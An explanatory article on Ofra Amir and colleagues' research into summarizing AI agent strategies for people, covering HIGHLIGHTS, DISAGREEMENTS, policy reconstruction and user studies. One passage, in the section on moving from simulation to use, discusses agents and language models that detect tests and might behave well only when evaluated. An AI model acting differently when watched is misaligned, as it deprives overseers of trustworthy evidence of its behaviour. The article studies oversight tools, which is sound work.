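# Ofra Amir's research on summarizing agent strategies for people

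## What a strategy summary is and why Amir and her colleagues proposed it

A strategy summary is a small selection of situations, with the action an AI agent takes in each, from which a person can learn what to expect of the agent in other situations. For example, the driver of a car that drives itself most of the time needs to know in advance when it will hand back control, perhaps in heavy rain or where roadworks have shifted the lanes. An explanation given after a handover comes too late to help with it, but a few minutes of video might prepare the driver if it showed some situations where the car gives up control and some where it keeps driving.

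Ofra Amir of the Technion in Haifa, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and David Sarne of Bar-Ilan University set out the idea in *Agent Strategy Summarization*. They presented the five-page paper in Stockholm in July 2018 at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents. It appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track, which is more for research proposals than for finished results. The driver who must anticipate a handover is one of its examples. In 2019 they expanded the proposal into a 17-page journal article, *Summarizing agent strategies*, which they call a "position piece".

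### States, actions and rewards

The proposal uses terms from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a robot vacuum has ten dirty patches left to clean. Its state describes its situation at one moment, giving its position, the patches that are still dirty, and its battery charge. Its actions are the moves it can make. The designer sets the reward, say 1 point for each clean patch and minus 20 for running out of battery in the middle of the floor. The policy, or strategy, is the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state.

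The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. When the vacuum's battery is almost empty, returning to the dock has a Q-value of 10, because the robot recharges and then cleans all ten patches. Cleaning one more patch first has a Q-value of minus 19, because the robot earns one point for the patch and then receives the penalty. With a full battery, starting on the left and starting on the right both have a Q-value of 10, so the choice makes no difference. An owner judging the robot learns far more from watching it when its battery is low. Amir's selection algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, turns this intuition into a formula.

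In the 2019 article, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent represents the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of reaching one state from another by a given action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. If the policy is stochastic, a single clip shows only one of the things the agent might have done.

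### The argument

People need to anticipate an agent's behavior for several reasons. A buyer may be choosing between interchangeable systems, such as Amir and colleagues' examples of Siri, Cortana and Alexa. A surgeon works better with a surgical robot when they know its strengths and weaknesses. Others must decide how much autonomy to give an agent, or whether to approve its strategy at all. These people need to know different things. A test score might be enough for the buyer, but the surgeon has to know what the robot will do next, and whoever approves the strategy will care most about the rare case that ends badly. Amir and colleagues expect a good summary to depend on the user's purpose.

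Amir and her colleagues think that telling people how an agent works is not enough for them to figure out how it will behave, because people find it hard to infer behavior from a design, and many agents rely on deep learning or on several models at once. They support this with research on mental models, the internal pictures that people use to predict what a system will do. In a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman concluded that these pictures are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that their ability to "run" a model in their heads is severely limited. He had watched people think aloud while solving arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. They pressed the clear button repeatedly, even on machines that did not need it, because one habit that worked everywhere was easier than remembering the differences between machines.

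Some of Norman's observations were informal, as he admits, and they concern calculators, text editors and cameras, but they support the claim that people understand their machines poorly. Amir and colleagues do not discuss a problem that these observations raise for their proposal: someone who can barely run a mental model will also have trouble running one that came from a summary. The 2019 article adds another reason for pessimism about designs, which is that people and agents probably differ in how they represent situations and reason about them.

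Listing the agent's action in every state is impractical because there are too many states. Ten features with ten possible values each already yield ten billion states, and a self-driving car takes in speed, weather, road conditions and readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners. Even an experienced driver has never encountered or thought of many of the important states. The examples in both papers are a child who runs out after a bouncing ball and a tire that explodes on a nearby car.

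Researchers already had many methods for explaining what an AI system had done. Amir and colleagues distinguish such explanations, which come after the fact (*ex post*), from descriptions given beforehand (*ex ante*) of what an agent is likely to do. They also distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which convey how the agent behaves across many situations. In their example, an agent recommends medical treatment. A local explanation might describe why the agent prescribed a particular medication to a patient, while a global summary might show patients in different medical states, or the course of their illness over time, with the treatment the agent would assign in each case.

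In most of the work Amir and her colleagues review, local explanations come after the fact, but the two distinctions are independent. A display of everything a robot has done so far covers many situations after the fact, while a navigation app that gives the reason for a detour before the turn explains a single decision in advance. A strategy summary is global and comes before the fact. It doesn't include reasons, so the doctor sees which treatment the agent would choose but not why. Amir and her colleagues therefore consider local explanations and strategy summaries complementary, and suggest attaching local explanations to the situations in a summary.

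Amir and her colleagues also claim, with varying confidence, that a few well-chosen examples can give people the understanding they lack. In the introductions to both papers, they write that with summaries "users gain a better understanding of the system". Later, when they review the research on mental models, they introduce the same idea with "We hypothesize". The second wording is accurate, because their only evidence in 2018 was a preliminary study from Amir's own group, in which summaries had helped people choose between agents.

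The argument depends mostly on this hypothesis. The need to anticipate agents, the weakness of mental models and the size of the state space would equally justify a question-answering system or a simplified model. Only the claim about examples is a reason to prefer summaries, and it holds only if people generalize correctly from the situations they saw to those they did not.

### Earlier methods

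The idea of teaching by selected examples predates 2018. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced two methods for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs. One of them, LIME, explains a single label after the classifier has assigned it. It fits a simple local model, which holds only for inputs near the one in question and shows which features determined the label.

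SP-LIME comes much closer to a strategy summary because it picks a fixed number of inputs and shows them with their labels and LIME explanations. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the algorithm adds up each feature's importance across the dataset, then greedily chooses inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features. Ribeiro and his co-authors asked people to pick the better of two classifiers, one of which had learned from biased data. People succeeded more often with SP-LIME's selection than with a random one, which indirectly supports the hypothesis about agents.

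Amir and colleagues say that such methods are "not applicable" to an agent that follows a long-term policy, because a classifier has no reward function or transitions. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a robot that takes a wrong turn in a damaged building changes every state that follows. "Not applicable" is a little strong, because one can treat a policy as a classifier that labels states with actions. Later researchers have done so: Saulières lists six works under policy summaries that use SHAP, a method for measuring how much each feature contributes to a model's output, which researchers mainly use on classifiers. But treating a policy this way leaves out what the actions lead to, which is the main concern for a driver or a surgeon.

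*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets people ask a robot questions about its policy. It works with hand-written conditional logic as well as with deep RL. Amir and colleagues object that such interfaces demand "much sophistication, knowledge and effort from users" and produce no automatic summaries. This somewhat understates what the system does, since Hayes and Shah report that it synthesizes descriptions of a policy on its own and helps non-experts diagnose faults. But users of a query system still have to pick the situations themselves, so they must think of the exploding tire before they can ask about it, whereas a good summary would include it unasked. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to ask questions once a summary has given them a starting point.

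A simplified model, such as a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy, covers every state. The tree runs a series of tests on a state's features to reach an action. But the model only approximates the agent, and may be wrong about it in places the user cannot see. Amir and colleagues chose instead to show the agent's actual behavior in a handful of states, which leaves the viewer to infer the rest. Much of the field seems to have preferred models. Saulières counts 88 works on interpretable policies, including 34 on models that imitate an opaque policy, compared with fewer than 30 works on policy summaries.

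### The framework and the 2019 additions

Amir and colleagues divide summarization into three components. The first, state extraction, is an algorithm that takes the agent's strategy and picks the states worth showing. The second, state representation, describes those states in terms that people understand. For instance, a rescue robot may work from raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The third is the interface, through which people view the summary, guide what it includes and explore further. Amir and colleagues see summarization as a collaboration between agents and people, in which experts in the field where the agent is used help decide how to represent the states.

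The 2018 paper already contains this framework and nearly all of the argument. The 2019 article makes the proposal easier to work on. It formally defines extraction as choosing a limited number of state-action pairs, given access to a simulator of the agent. It illustrates most of the framework with one example, robots that search for victims after an earthquake. It also adds policy reconstruction as a principle for selecting states, which judges a summary by whether someone can infer the agent's whole policy from it, and replaces a short paragraph on evaluation with a list of seven measures. It identifies the closest existing work as a method by Sandy Huang and colleagues for choosing trajectories, or runs of consecutive states and actions, that reveal a robot's objectives.

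The wording also became more cautious. In 2018 Amir and her colleagues wrote that the methods "will enable" parents and educators to choose better educational systems, but by 2019 they wrote that the methods "have potential to enable" this. They kept their hypothesis about mental models word for word, although they could by then cite more preliminary results.

The framework is still in use. Saulières introduces policy summaries with the same three components in a survey of more than 250 papers, though the journal lists Amir as the survey's associate editor, so it is not entirely independent evidence of the framework's influence. Amir's group still cites the 2018 paper, most recently in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which deals with summaries in words.

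### From simulation to use

Beyond convenience, Amir and colleagues discuss trust and how much autonomy to grant agents. They expect summaries to help assure legislators, highway authorities and car buyers about autonomous vehicles, "potentially leading to shorter approval cycles". This requires the agent to behave on the road as it does in the simulations the examples come from, and neither paper gives a reason to think it will.

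A footnote in the 2019 article partly addresses this by defining an agent as "any system for which strategy can be formally captured or simulated", which excludes systems that nobody can simulate. But a summary needs more than a faithful copy of the agent. The simulator must also present the states that the agent will meet in use, because a policy that does well in one set of states can fail in another.

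Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether viewers could predict an agent's behavior in states unlike those they had been shown. They trained an agent in a grid world of four connected rooms, always starting it in the same room, and showed online participants ten clips. Then they placed the agent in another room, where it usually failed, and asked which of three continuations was its real behavior. Participants who had seen random clips from the original starting room were right 4 percent of the time, and those who had seen "critical" clips, chosen for moments when the agent strongly favored one action, were right 15 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

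Scores that far below chance suggest that the clips misled people. One of the wrong continuations showed an agent succeeding, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Participants who watched clips that began from a wide spread of positions, including the new room, scored 36 percent, which was significantly better than with the other clips but hardly above guessing. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail, and their accuracy ranged from 63 to 69 percent, with no significant difference among the three kinds of clip.

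The first task had only ten participants per condition, so the exact percentages mean little. The experimenters had also picked a policy that fails in the new room, and none of the clips from the original starting room went there, which put ordinary summaries at about as great a disadvantage as possible. Still, the test exposes a gap in the argument, because examples can be accurate and well chosen from those available, yet leave people worse informed about the cases that matter.

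The agent in that experiment could not exploit the difference between training and test. Some agents might, by behaving well only when they detect a test. The founding papers do not discuss such agents, which is understandable in work about vacuum robots, trading programs and cars. A single RL policy can behave this way if the state contains cues that reveal the test. Every clip from the simulator then includes those cues, so no method of selecting clips can show how the agent behaves without them.

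Language models can now pick up cues of this sort. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to tell the difference, and a model with that ability may not act on it. Still, anyone who approves an agent of this kind based on simulated clips would want to compare them with recordings from actual use.

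## Choosing which situations to show

Anyone who wants to summarize an agent must first decide which of its many situations to include. In the 2019 article, Amir and colleagues write the summary as a set of k state-action pairs, chosen with the help of a simulator:

T = ⟨(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (sₖ, aₖ)⟩

One version of the problem fixes the number of examples, k, to limit the time and effort viewers need, but k examples may not be enough. In the other version, the designer names a guarantee, such as coverage of the state space, and looks for the smallest set of examples that meets it. That set could be too long for anyone to watch.

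The definition does not specify what makes one set of states better than another. The 2019 article suggests several criteria: how much is at stake in a state, how varied the states are, how likely the agent is to encounter them, whether two agents act differently in them, and whether people would treat them as special cases. Its other principle, policy reconstruction, depends on how people generalize from examples.

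### Importance

Ofra Amir and Dan Amir of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem presented a selection algorithm at the same 2018 conference as the original proposal. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines a state as important if different actions there lead to very different outcomes. The robot vacuum with an almost empty battery was in such a state. The idea comes from research on agents that teach other agents, where a teacher that can give only a little advice should give it when a mistake would have serious consequences. Saulières traces the idea to a 1996 work by Clouse.

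The importance of a state s is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the actions available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Other papers have used different gaps. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, subtract the second-best Q-value from the best. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value instead. Illustrative numbers for three states of a robot vacuum with three possible actions show why the choice matters.

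| State | Q-values | Best minus worst, I(s) | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of a staircase | 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 1 | 20.3 |
| At a junction with one good route | 10, 2, 1 | 9 | 8 | 5.7 |
| At the top of a staircase, before learning that a fall is fatal | 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

I(s) is 60 at the staircase and 9 at the junction. The gap between the best and second-best actions reverses the order, at 1 for the staircase and 8 for the junction, because two of the three actions at the staircase are safe and nearly equal. I(s) is therefore high in states where some action would be a disaster, even if the agent is very unlikely to choose it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this makes the measure unsuitable where there are many possible actions. For example, a car on an empty road can always swerve into the barrier, so almost every moment of the drive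 would score highly.

HIGHLIGHTS turns the scores into a video as follows:

1. The program runs the agent in simulation and computes I(s) for every state the agent reaches.
2. It keeps a queue of up to k states. While the queue has room, any state can enter. Once the queue is full, a new state enters only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring state there, which then drops out.
3. It saves each chosen state as part of a clip, because one frame of a moving car reveals little. In Amir and Amir's experiments a clip ran for 40 states and ended ten states after the chosen one.
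4. After choosing a state, it passes over the next 50, which keeps the clips from overlapping.
5. It stops after a set number of simulations, 50 in the experiments, and the clips left in the queue form the summary.

The method needs little computation and memory because it goes through the simulations once and stores only a handful of clips. But because the program pauses after each choice, it may miss the peak of a danger that builds gradually. It may choose the first state that scores high enough and then pass over the peak, which viewers will see only if it comes within the next ten states.

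### Blind spots

None of the three formulas solves the problem in the last row of the table. A vacuum that has not learned that a fall is fatal assigns similar Q-values to all its actions at the top of the stairs. That state scores 2, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves it out, although it is the one a supervisor would most want to see.

Amir and Amir recognize that low-quality agents may fail to identify the states that people consider important. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if at least one of them had learned about stairs. The 2019 article nevertheless suggests that emphasizing important states might be the best way to help an operator find a rescue robot's blind spots. That could work when the robot chooses badly, but only if its Q-values show that the choice matters.

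Huang and colleagues hoped that viewers would notice what was missing from a list of critical states. If a car's list contains no red lights, a passenger could infer that the car doesn't treat them as critical, and refuse to ride in it. They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using sets of critical states they had assembled by hand. One set was correct, another lacked the states in which the paddle has to move up quickly to reach the ball, and a third showed the paddle making a wrong move.

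Participants who saw the wrong move trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set, but those who saw the incomplete set rated it no lower. They were somewhat more inclined to take control in critical moments, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about a dozen people per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

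In Huang and colleagues' second study, 60 people compared two trained highway-driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states of each policy chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often, while those who had watched a minute of driving or a set of random states did not. But two of the worse policy's critical states were visibly not critical, and the others tended to show easier traffic, so people who saw these states had visible evidence of a problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that spotting a missing state is difficult because users must correctly work out which other states the robot treats as critical.

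### Coverage

Choosing situations by importance alone can also fill a summary with very similar situations. In the 2019 article's example, a summary of a rescue robot might show it avoiding one collapse after another. A summary with better coverage would also show it encountering a fire, navigating with poor visibility, and searching for victims who are far apart.

Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in step 2. Suppose a Pac-Man summary has room for two clips and holds an escape from a ghost (importance 60) and a power pellet (importance 40). The agent then escapes from a ghost again (importance 50). The basic version compares 50 with the lowest score in the summary, 40, and replaces the pellet with the new escape, which leaves two escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new clip with the most similar clip in the summary, the first escape. Because 50 is lower than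 60, it rejects the new escape and keeps the pellet.

This requires a measure of how similar two states are, which is easy to define when a state is a list of numbers but harder when it is a camera image. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is also better at preserving the variety already in the summary than at adding to it, because even a state unlike anything in the summary has to score higher than the clip it most resembles, however slight the resemblance. For example, it would reject a new kind of situation that scored 55 if that situation were closer to the ghost escape than to the pellet.

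### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, each made of five clips with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for every correct choice.

The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with the first five clips of the agent's play and with five random clips. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. A ratio of 2.38 means that someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

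Participants who saw the first clips did worst at choosing between the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 episodes, which should have been the easiest comparison. The better agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and participants held this against it. Anyone who judges an agent by watching it from the start until they run out of time could be misled in the same way. HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips only in the comparison between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes.

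The second experiment, with 48 new participants, confirmed the advantage over random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly beat HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes (odds ratio 4.2). Amir and colleagues wrote in 2019 that considering coverage "substantially improved" people's ability to assess agents, which is a broader claim than this result supports. Participants explaining their choices often mentioned that the weaker agent's summary showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, so much of the difference may come from a clip that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV happened to include. Testing many summaries of many agents would show whether it reliably includes such clips.

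Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made participants more confident than the basic version did in the easiest comparison, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. This makes blind spots more dangerous, because viewers can be confident without knowing that they are missing something.

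Participants also rated which summaries were more helpful, and in the first experiment they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the best agent. Amir and Amir offer two explanations: a skilled agent has more to show, and a poorly trained agent's Q-values are less accurate, which makes the selection worse. If the second explanation is right, selecting situations by importance works least well for the agents that most need scrutiny.

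### Likelihood

A viewer who sees five narrow escapes in a row may conclude that the agent is always in trouble. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choices by citing a single event. They recommended that summaries reflect and convey how likely each situation is, but HIGHLIGHTS does neither.

The simplest way to take likelihood into account is to pick clips at random from the agent's play, since common states then appear more often. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses this method as a baseline under the name "frequency sampling".

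The 2022 study adopted likelihood-based selection from earlier work by Huber and colleagues. Amir and Amir drew their random clips in the same way, so their experiments also compared importance with likelihood, and selecting by importance worked better. But their participants had to pick the better player, while someone who will work next to a robot every day may care more about what it usually does.

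Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) tried a wider range of criteria in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Their program counts how often an agent visits each state and how often it takes each action there, then uses the counts to find common situations, rare ones, and ones where the agent's choices are uncertain. In their 2018 proposal, Amir and colleagues had also suggested showing states where the agent is less confident.

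Sequeira and Gervasio trained video-game agents with different strengths and limitations, and showed people summaries based on different criteria. Summaries with only good moments or only bad ones led people to expect the wrong level of performance. Summaries that combined frequently and infrequently visited states gave people a correct idea of the agent's general ability. This result supports the 2018 paper's suggestion to account for both common and rare states.

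### Disagreement between agents

Two good agents may rate the same states as important and act identically in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS videos will then look alike, even if the agents differ greatly elsewhere. Amir and Amir suggested in 2018 that someone comparing two agents might learn more from states where their actions differ. Amitai and Amir built and tested DISAGREEMENTS, a method that shows such states.

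The program lets one agent, the Leader, play while it checks what the other, the Disagreer, would do in each state. When their choices differ, it lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the state where they differed. The agents later swap roles because the Leader determines which states come up.

This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right. The program ranks them by comparing the states they lead to. It rescales each agent's Q-values to between 0 and 1 and uses an agent's highest Q-value in a state as that agent's value for the state. It then adds the two agents' values for the state where the Leader ends up, does the same for the Disagreer, and takes the difference between the totals.

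For example, if both agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and the Disagreer's at 0.3, the totals are 1.8 and 0.6, and the disagreement scores 1.2. If each agent instead values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both totals are 1.2 and the disagreement scores zero. The ranking therefore favors cases where both agents give the same final state the lower value, and can miss cases where each agent values its own final state more highly.

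The results of Amitai and Amir's two experiments fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p = 0.018 for the two weaker agents, and below 0.001 for the other pairs). Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

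In the second experiment, 45 people watched highway-driving agents with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars, and judged which agent showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in only one of the two pairings. Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to coincidence, because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one agent showed it in the bottom lane. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly in either experiment. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same definition of disagreement for the harder task of comparing what agents prefer.

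The layout may have contributed as much as the selection of situations to the Frogger result, because DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on the screen in the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS gave each agent its own video. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) kept the layout constant in *Assessing Policy Updates*. The 280 participants in their analysis corrected the moves of an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. The program then offered an updated policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. Before accepting or rejecting the update, three groups saw the two policies side by side, one on the board where they had given the corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration.

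The group that saw the board with the greatest difference judged which policy was better across 18 boards significantly more accurately than any other group. When the update was harmful, this group was correct 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for the group that saw the original board. Satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the better method.

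This is good evidence that the choice of situation matters in comparisons. Solomon and colleagues chose the board by the game's actual score instead of the agents' own Q-values, which suggests a way to catch some flaws that Q-values miss. If one policy walks into lava and the other doesn't, their scores will differ even if neither policy's Q-values reflect the danger. Outside a game, though, someone has to supply a score that captures what the user wants. A flaw that both policies share also won't show up as a difference.

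### Situations that people distinguish

The remaining proposal in the founding papers starts from people's judgment. Researchers give people a working agent that lacks only a strategy and ask them to program the strategy they would use themselves, with a programmer's help if necessary. Researchers had already used such peer-designed agents to predict how people behave in negotiations, online markets and parking lots.

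Amir and colleagues propose using the programs to identify which situations their designers thought worth distinguishing. If many people who program a rescue robot write a separate rule for smoke, a summary should show what the robot does in smoke. Researchers could find such situations by reading the code, looking for points where the programs diverge, or grouping states that most of the programs treat alike.

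This could bring the vacuum's staircase back into the summary, since people know about stairs regardless of what the robot has learned. The founding papers report no experiment on this approach, and it would take far more work than computing I(s) because every new task needs its own set of programs. People also can't write rules for situations they haven't thought of, which may include an exploding tire.

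## What people infer from the examples, and how understanding is measured

Policy reconstruction measures a summary by what a learner could work out from it. Ratings based on importance, coverage or likelihood don't account for what a viewer will conclude from the situations shown. Amir and colleagues relate policy reconstruction to machine teaching, which searches for the examples that teach a known learning algorithm a given lesson. When the learner is a person, the program has to rely on an assumption about how people generalize.

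### Two readings of one clip

Viewers may interpret the examples through imitation learning (IL), expecting the agent to repeat what it did in similar states. They may instead use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring the agent's goal and then working out which actions would achieve it.

Suppose a clip shows a robot turning left at a junction, toward an exit. At the next junction, which looks similar, the exit is on the right. A viewer who imitates what the clip showed expects another left turn, while a viewer who infers that the robot's goal is the exit expects a right turn. Both readings fit the clip, so two sensible people can learn different policies from the same summary. The first viewer also needs to see a clip of a right turn. The second would learn more from a clip that rules out other goals, such as one where the robot passes a charging station on its way to the exit.

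Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as:

maximize ρ(π̂(T, M), π\*) over summaries T of length k

M is the way a viewer is assumed to generalize from the examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would reconstruct from the summary T, π\* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. Amir and Doshi-Velez are among the paper's four authors.

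For imitators, the program predicts the action in an unseen state from the actions in similar states. It builds the summary by repeatedly adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. For viewers who infer goals, it treats each action as evidence about the reward. If the robot turns left when it could have turned right, turning left must be worth at least as much as turning right. The program adds trajectories until they rule out every reward function that the full policy would rule out, or until the summary is full.

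### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Lage and colleagues simulated both kinds of viewer in three settings: a nine-by-nine grid of colored tiles with different rewards, a small Pac-Man board with one food pellet and one ghost, and a simulator of HIV treatment. In the HIV simulator, the state consists of six biomarkers and the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. The simulated viewers predicted actions best from summaries made for their own way of generalizing, except in Pac-Man, where viewers who inferred goals did about as well with the summary made for imitators.

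The researchers then recruited 147 people online for the HIV and grid tasks. Each person saw one summary, which stayed on the screen, and predicted the agent's action in nine other states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated viewers on the same nine states. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time in the HIV task and 20 percent in the grid task.

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated imitator | Simulated viewer who infers goals | People |
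|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Lage and colleagues chose summaries and test states because they showed a clear effect in simulation, so the simulated figures exaggerate the harm a mismatch usually does. The human results are weaker. In the HIV task, 78 percent of participants described something like imitation when asked how they had made their predictions, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary made for imitators did significantly better (p < 0.001), as the theory predicts. But that summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed 12 states in runs of three, so some of the advantage may have come from the greater variety.

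In the grid, 27 percent of people described inferring a goal, 15 percent described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no significant difference. How people reasoned seemed to matter much more. Those who described inferring a goal were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation. But these groups had only 20 and 11 members, and people weren't assigned a way of reasoning, so those who inferred goals may have been better at the task anyway.

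Some participants used features that neither model included. A few thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated by tile color. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. So even when people do imitate, a program built on that assumption can still mispredict which states they will consider similar.

### The driving study

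Before leading the study of critical states, Sandy Huang tested summaries for viewers who infer goals. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues simulated a self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Viewers had to learn how the self-driving car traded off its distance from the other car against factors such as smooth driving and reaching its goal.

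A viewer who reasoned perfectly would discard every objective for which the car's route was not exactly the best one, and would need only one example. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could reason this precisely, so they also tried five models of approximate reasoning. In the model that worked best, the viewer discards an objective only if it would have produced a visibly different route.

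After watching the examples, participants saw six new traffic situations and picked the car's route from four options. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as a positive score if they were right and a negative score if they were wrong. Examples chosen with the best approximate model led to higher scores than the single example chosen with the perfect-reasoner model (p = 0.025), but not significantly higher scores than eight random examples (p = 0.23). Showing more examples did not help by itself.

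People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. A viewer who imitates the examples would make this mistake, although Huang and colleagues had chosen the examples for viewers who infer goals.

Huang and colleagues then added examples of the missing maneuvers to the best model's selection, and this combination beat random examples (p = 0.049). Showing one random example of each maneuver did not (p = 0.159). This is modest support for modeling the viewer. They chose the best of the five models after seeing the results, and a p-value of 0.049 would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons they made. Their score also combines accuracy with confidence, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people were right more often.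 The finding that one-sided examples do harm is more useful to a designer, because it is a reason to include both maneuvers however the viewer reasons.

### Fitting the summary to the viewer

One of two remedies that Amir and colleagues suggest for a mismatch is to generate many summaries and choose one that works for several kinds of viewer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for such summaries in the same three settings in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, using only simulated viewers. In Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, some summaries worked better than others for kinds of viewer they were not made for. In Pac-Man, imitators learned more from two-step trajectories than from longer ones. In the grid, no summary worked well for both kinds of viewer. This remedy may therefore fail where designers most need it, because the grid is also where people in the other study were most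 divided in how they reasoned.

The other remedy is to find out how a particular viewer generalizes. A program could show a simple summary, ask the viewer what the agent would do in other situations, and adapt the next summary to the answers. It could also explain how to interpret the examples.

Several later methods model what the viewer believes, but still assume that the viewer infers goals. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. A viewer learns that the robot is penalized for crossing mud, but not how heavily, and might expect it to take a four-step detour too. A clip of it driving through the mud instead puts an upper limit on the penalty. Their program looks for such surprises by comparing the robot's route with the routes a viewer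 would expect.

Lee and colleagues tested their program on 216 people, modeling all of them as starting with the same beliefs. On difficult predictions, participants were right 44 percent of the time with the program's examples and 37 percent with examples from an earlier method. On easy predictions, they were right 83 percent of the time with the program's examples and 90 percent with the earlier method's. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that the program's first few examples were too far from what people expected.

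A Bayesian method from 2025 also starts from the viewer's current beliefs. Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein describe it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. The program samples reward functions that the viewer might believe in and scores each possible action by a ratio:

score = P(action given the true reward) ÷ average P(action given the sampled rewards)

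An action that the agent takes with probability 0.9 scores 3 if the viewer expects it with probability 0.3, but only 1 if the viewer also expects it with probability 0.9. The program plans a sequence of high-scoring actions, so it favors behavior that is typical of the agent but unexpected to the viewer. Choudhury and colleagues report that it gave simulated viewers a more accurate idea of the reward than baseline methods did. They left testing it on people and comparing it with other machine-teaching methods to future work.

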